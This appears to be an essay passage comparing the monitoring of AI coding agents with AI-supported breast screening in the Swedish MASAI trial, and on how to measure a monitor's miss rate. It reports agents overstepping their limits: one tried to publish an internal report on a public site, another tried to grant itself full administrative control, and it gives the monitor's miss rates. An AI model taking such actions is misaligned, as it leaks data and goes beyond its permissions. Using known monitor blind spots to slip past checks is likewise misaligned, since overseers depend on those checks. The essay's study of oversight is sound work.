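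People can reverse an action only if someone notices the problem, and some actions can't be reversed at all. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The monitor blocked the attempt, but if the report had been published, restoring a backup would not have made it secret again.

For such actions, an organisation can restrict what the agent can do. In another case, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The monitor stopped it, but an agent without the authority to assign that role could not have done so even if the monitor had failed. However, such restrictions mean people must do more of the work themselves.

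### Breast screening in Sweden

The best large test of dividing work between people and AI is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support.

In the AI-supported screening that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists looked at the marks only after reading the images without them. The radiologists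 always made the final decision about whether to call a woman back for more tests.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported cancer detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reported the latest results, which cover interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

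| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

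Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI support and found 29% more cancers, with about the same rate of false alarms. The trial tested whether AI support would raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result narrowly met the trial's standard. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". There were fewer interval cancers with AI support, 82 compared with 93, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

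AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the gap. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer raises the share that screening detects but does not help the patient. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the number of harmless cancers that doctors found and treated.

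The AI also divided the radiologists' work into groups of examinations with very different rates of cancer. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found cancer in 1 of every 14 examinations that the AI scored 10, 1 in 212 that it scored 8 or 9, and about 1 in 5,000 that it scored lower. The 1.2% of examinations that the AI rated most suspicious contained 56% of the cancers found.

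Lång and colleagues hoped to use the effect of prevalence on people's judgment. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew an examination was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. But radiologists may be least suspicious of the cancers that the AI has underrated. The interval cancer results suggest that any harm from this did not outweigh the benefits across the whole trial.

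### What other settings lack

Researchers could reach these conclusions because they eventually learned, for most of the women, whether cancer had been present. When a radiologist called a woman back, further tests, with a biopsy if necessary, showed whether she had cancer. If screening missed a cancer that later caused symptoms, the diagnosis usually appeared in medical records within two years. Researchers could therefore count misses without relying on the AI or the radiologists to notice them.

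Many automated decisions never get such a test. A lender doesn't learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, and a company may never discover that a coding agent copied an access token to the wrong place. So two organisations could divide the work as MASAI did and get very different results without knowing it.

MASAI also kept at least one radiologist reading every examination. Going from two readers to one is a smaller change than going from one to none, as auto mode does for most actions. Cancer was rare, but about 70 times as common as dangerous actions in the example above. Someone attacking a coding agent can also keep trying until an attack works, whereas tumours don't change in response to the software.

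Sixteen radiologists at one centre read all the mammograms in the trial. They were unusually well prepared, as 14 of them had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. Lång and colleagues warn that reports of the AI's safety could lead radiologists to rely on it too much over time. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors' unaided detection of adenomas, growths that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. The study compared results before and after the change, so something else may have caused the fall. Still, a division of labour that depends on skilled people could gradually weaken their skills.

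### Measuring the monitor's own reliability

When later events don't reveal whether a monitor was right, developers can test it on cases they already know to be bad, as employers test human reviewers with planted errors. With enough cases, such a test can measure the miss rate precisely. Anthropic's monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks, so its true miss rate for leaks of that kind is probably between about 4% and 7%. The 17% miss rate for real overreach is much less certain, because it comes from only 52 cases.

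The more precise figure may still be a poor guide to real failures. Artificial cases can be easier to catch than real ones because they are more obvious, or harder because someone designed them to defeat the monitor. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% miss rate on Apollo Research's artificial attacks as the rate in ordinary use.

Real failures are better evidence, but they are scarce. Estimating a miss rate of about 17% to within five percentage points takes around 220 cases. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, agents will take about 2.2 million actions to produce 220 dangerous ones. Someone has to find these without relying on the monitor, because a sample the monitor collected would leave out the failures it missed.

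The failures that people find may not be typical either. Suppose half of all dangerous actions are obvious and half are subtle. The monitor misses 5% of the obvious ones and 35% of the subtle ones, so its true miss rate is 20%. If users notice 40% of the obvious actions but only 10% of the subtle ones, most of the cases they report will be obvious. The monitor will have missed only 11% of the reported cases, and collecting more reports of the same kind will not bring that estimate closer to 20%.

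A developer could reduce this bias by investigating a random sample of sessions in depth, using evidence the monitor didn't have, such as the state of the servers afterwards. This is expensive, and if failures are rare, the sample may contain none. It is more practical where outcomes can be checked automatically, for example by comparing payments with later complaints and bank records.

Each new version of a monitor also needs its own test. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers could run updated software on them and compare the results with the known outcomes. A company could do the same with records of its agents' real failures, as long as it set aside some that the monitor's developers never used.

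Good results on stored cases may not carry over to a new workplace. Sánchez cites a system that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, they found an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.
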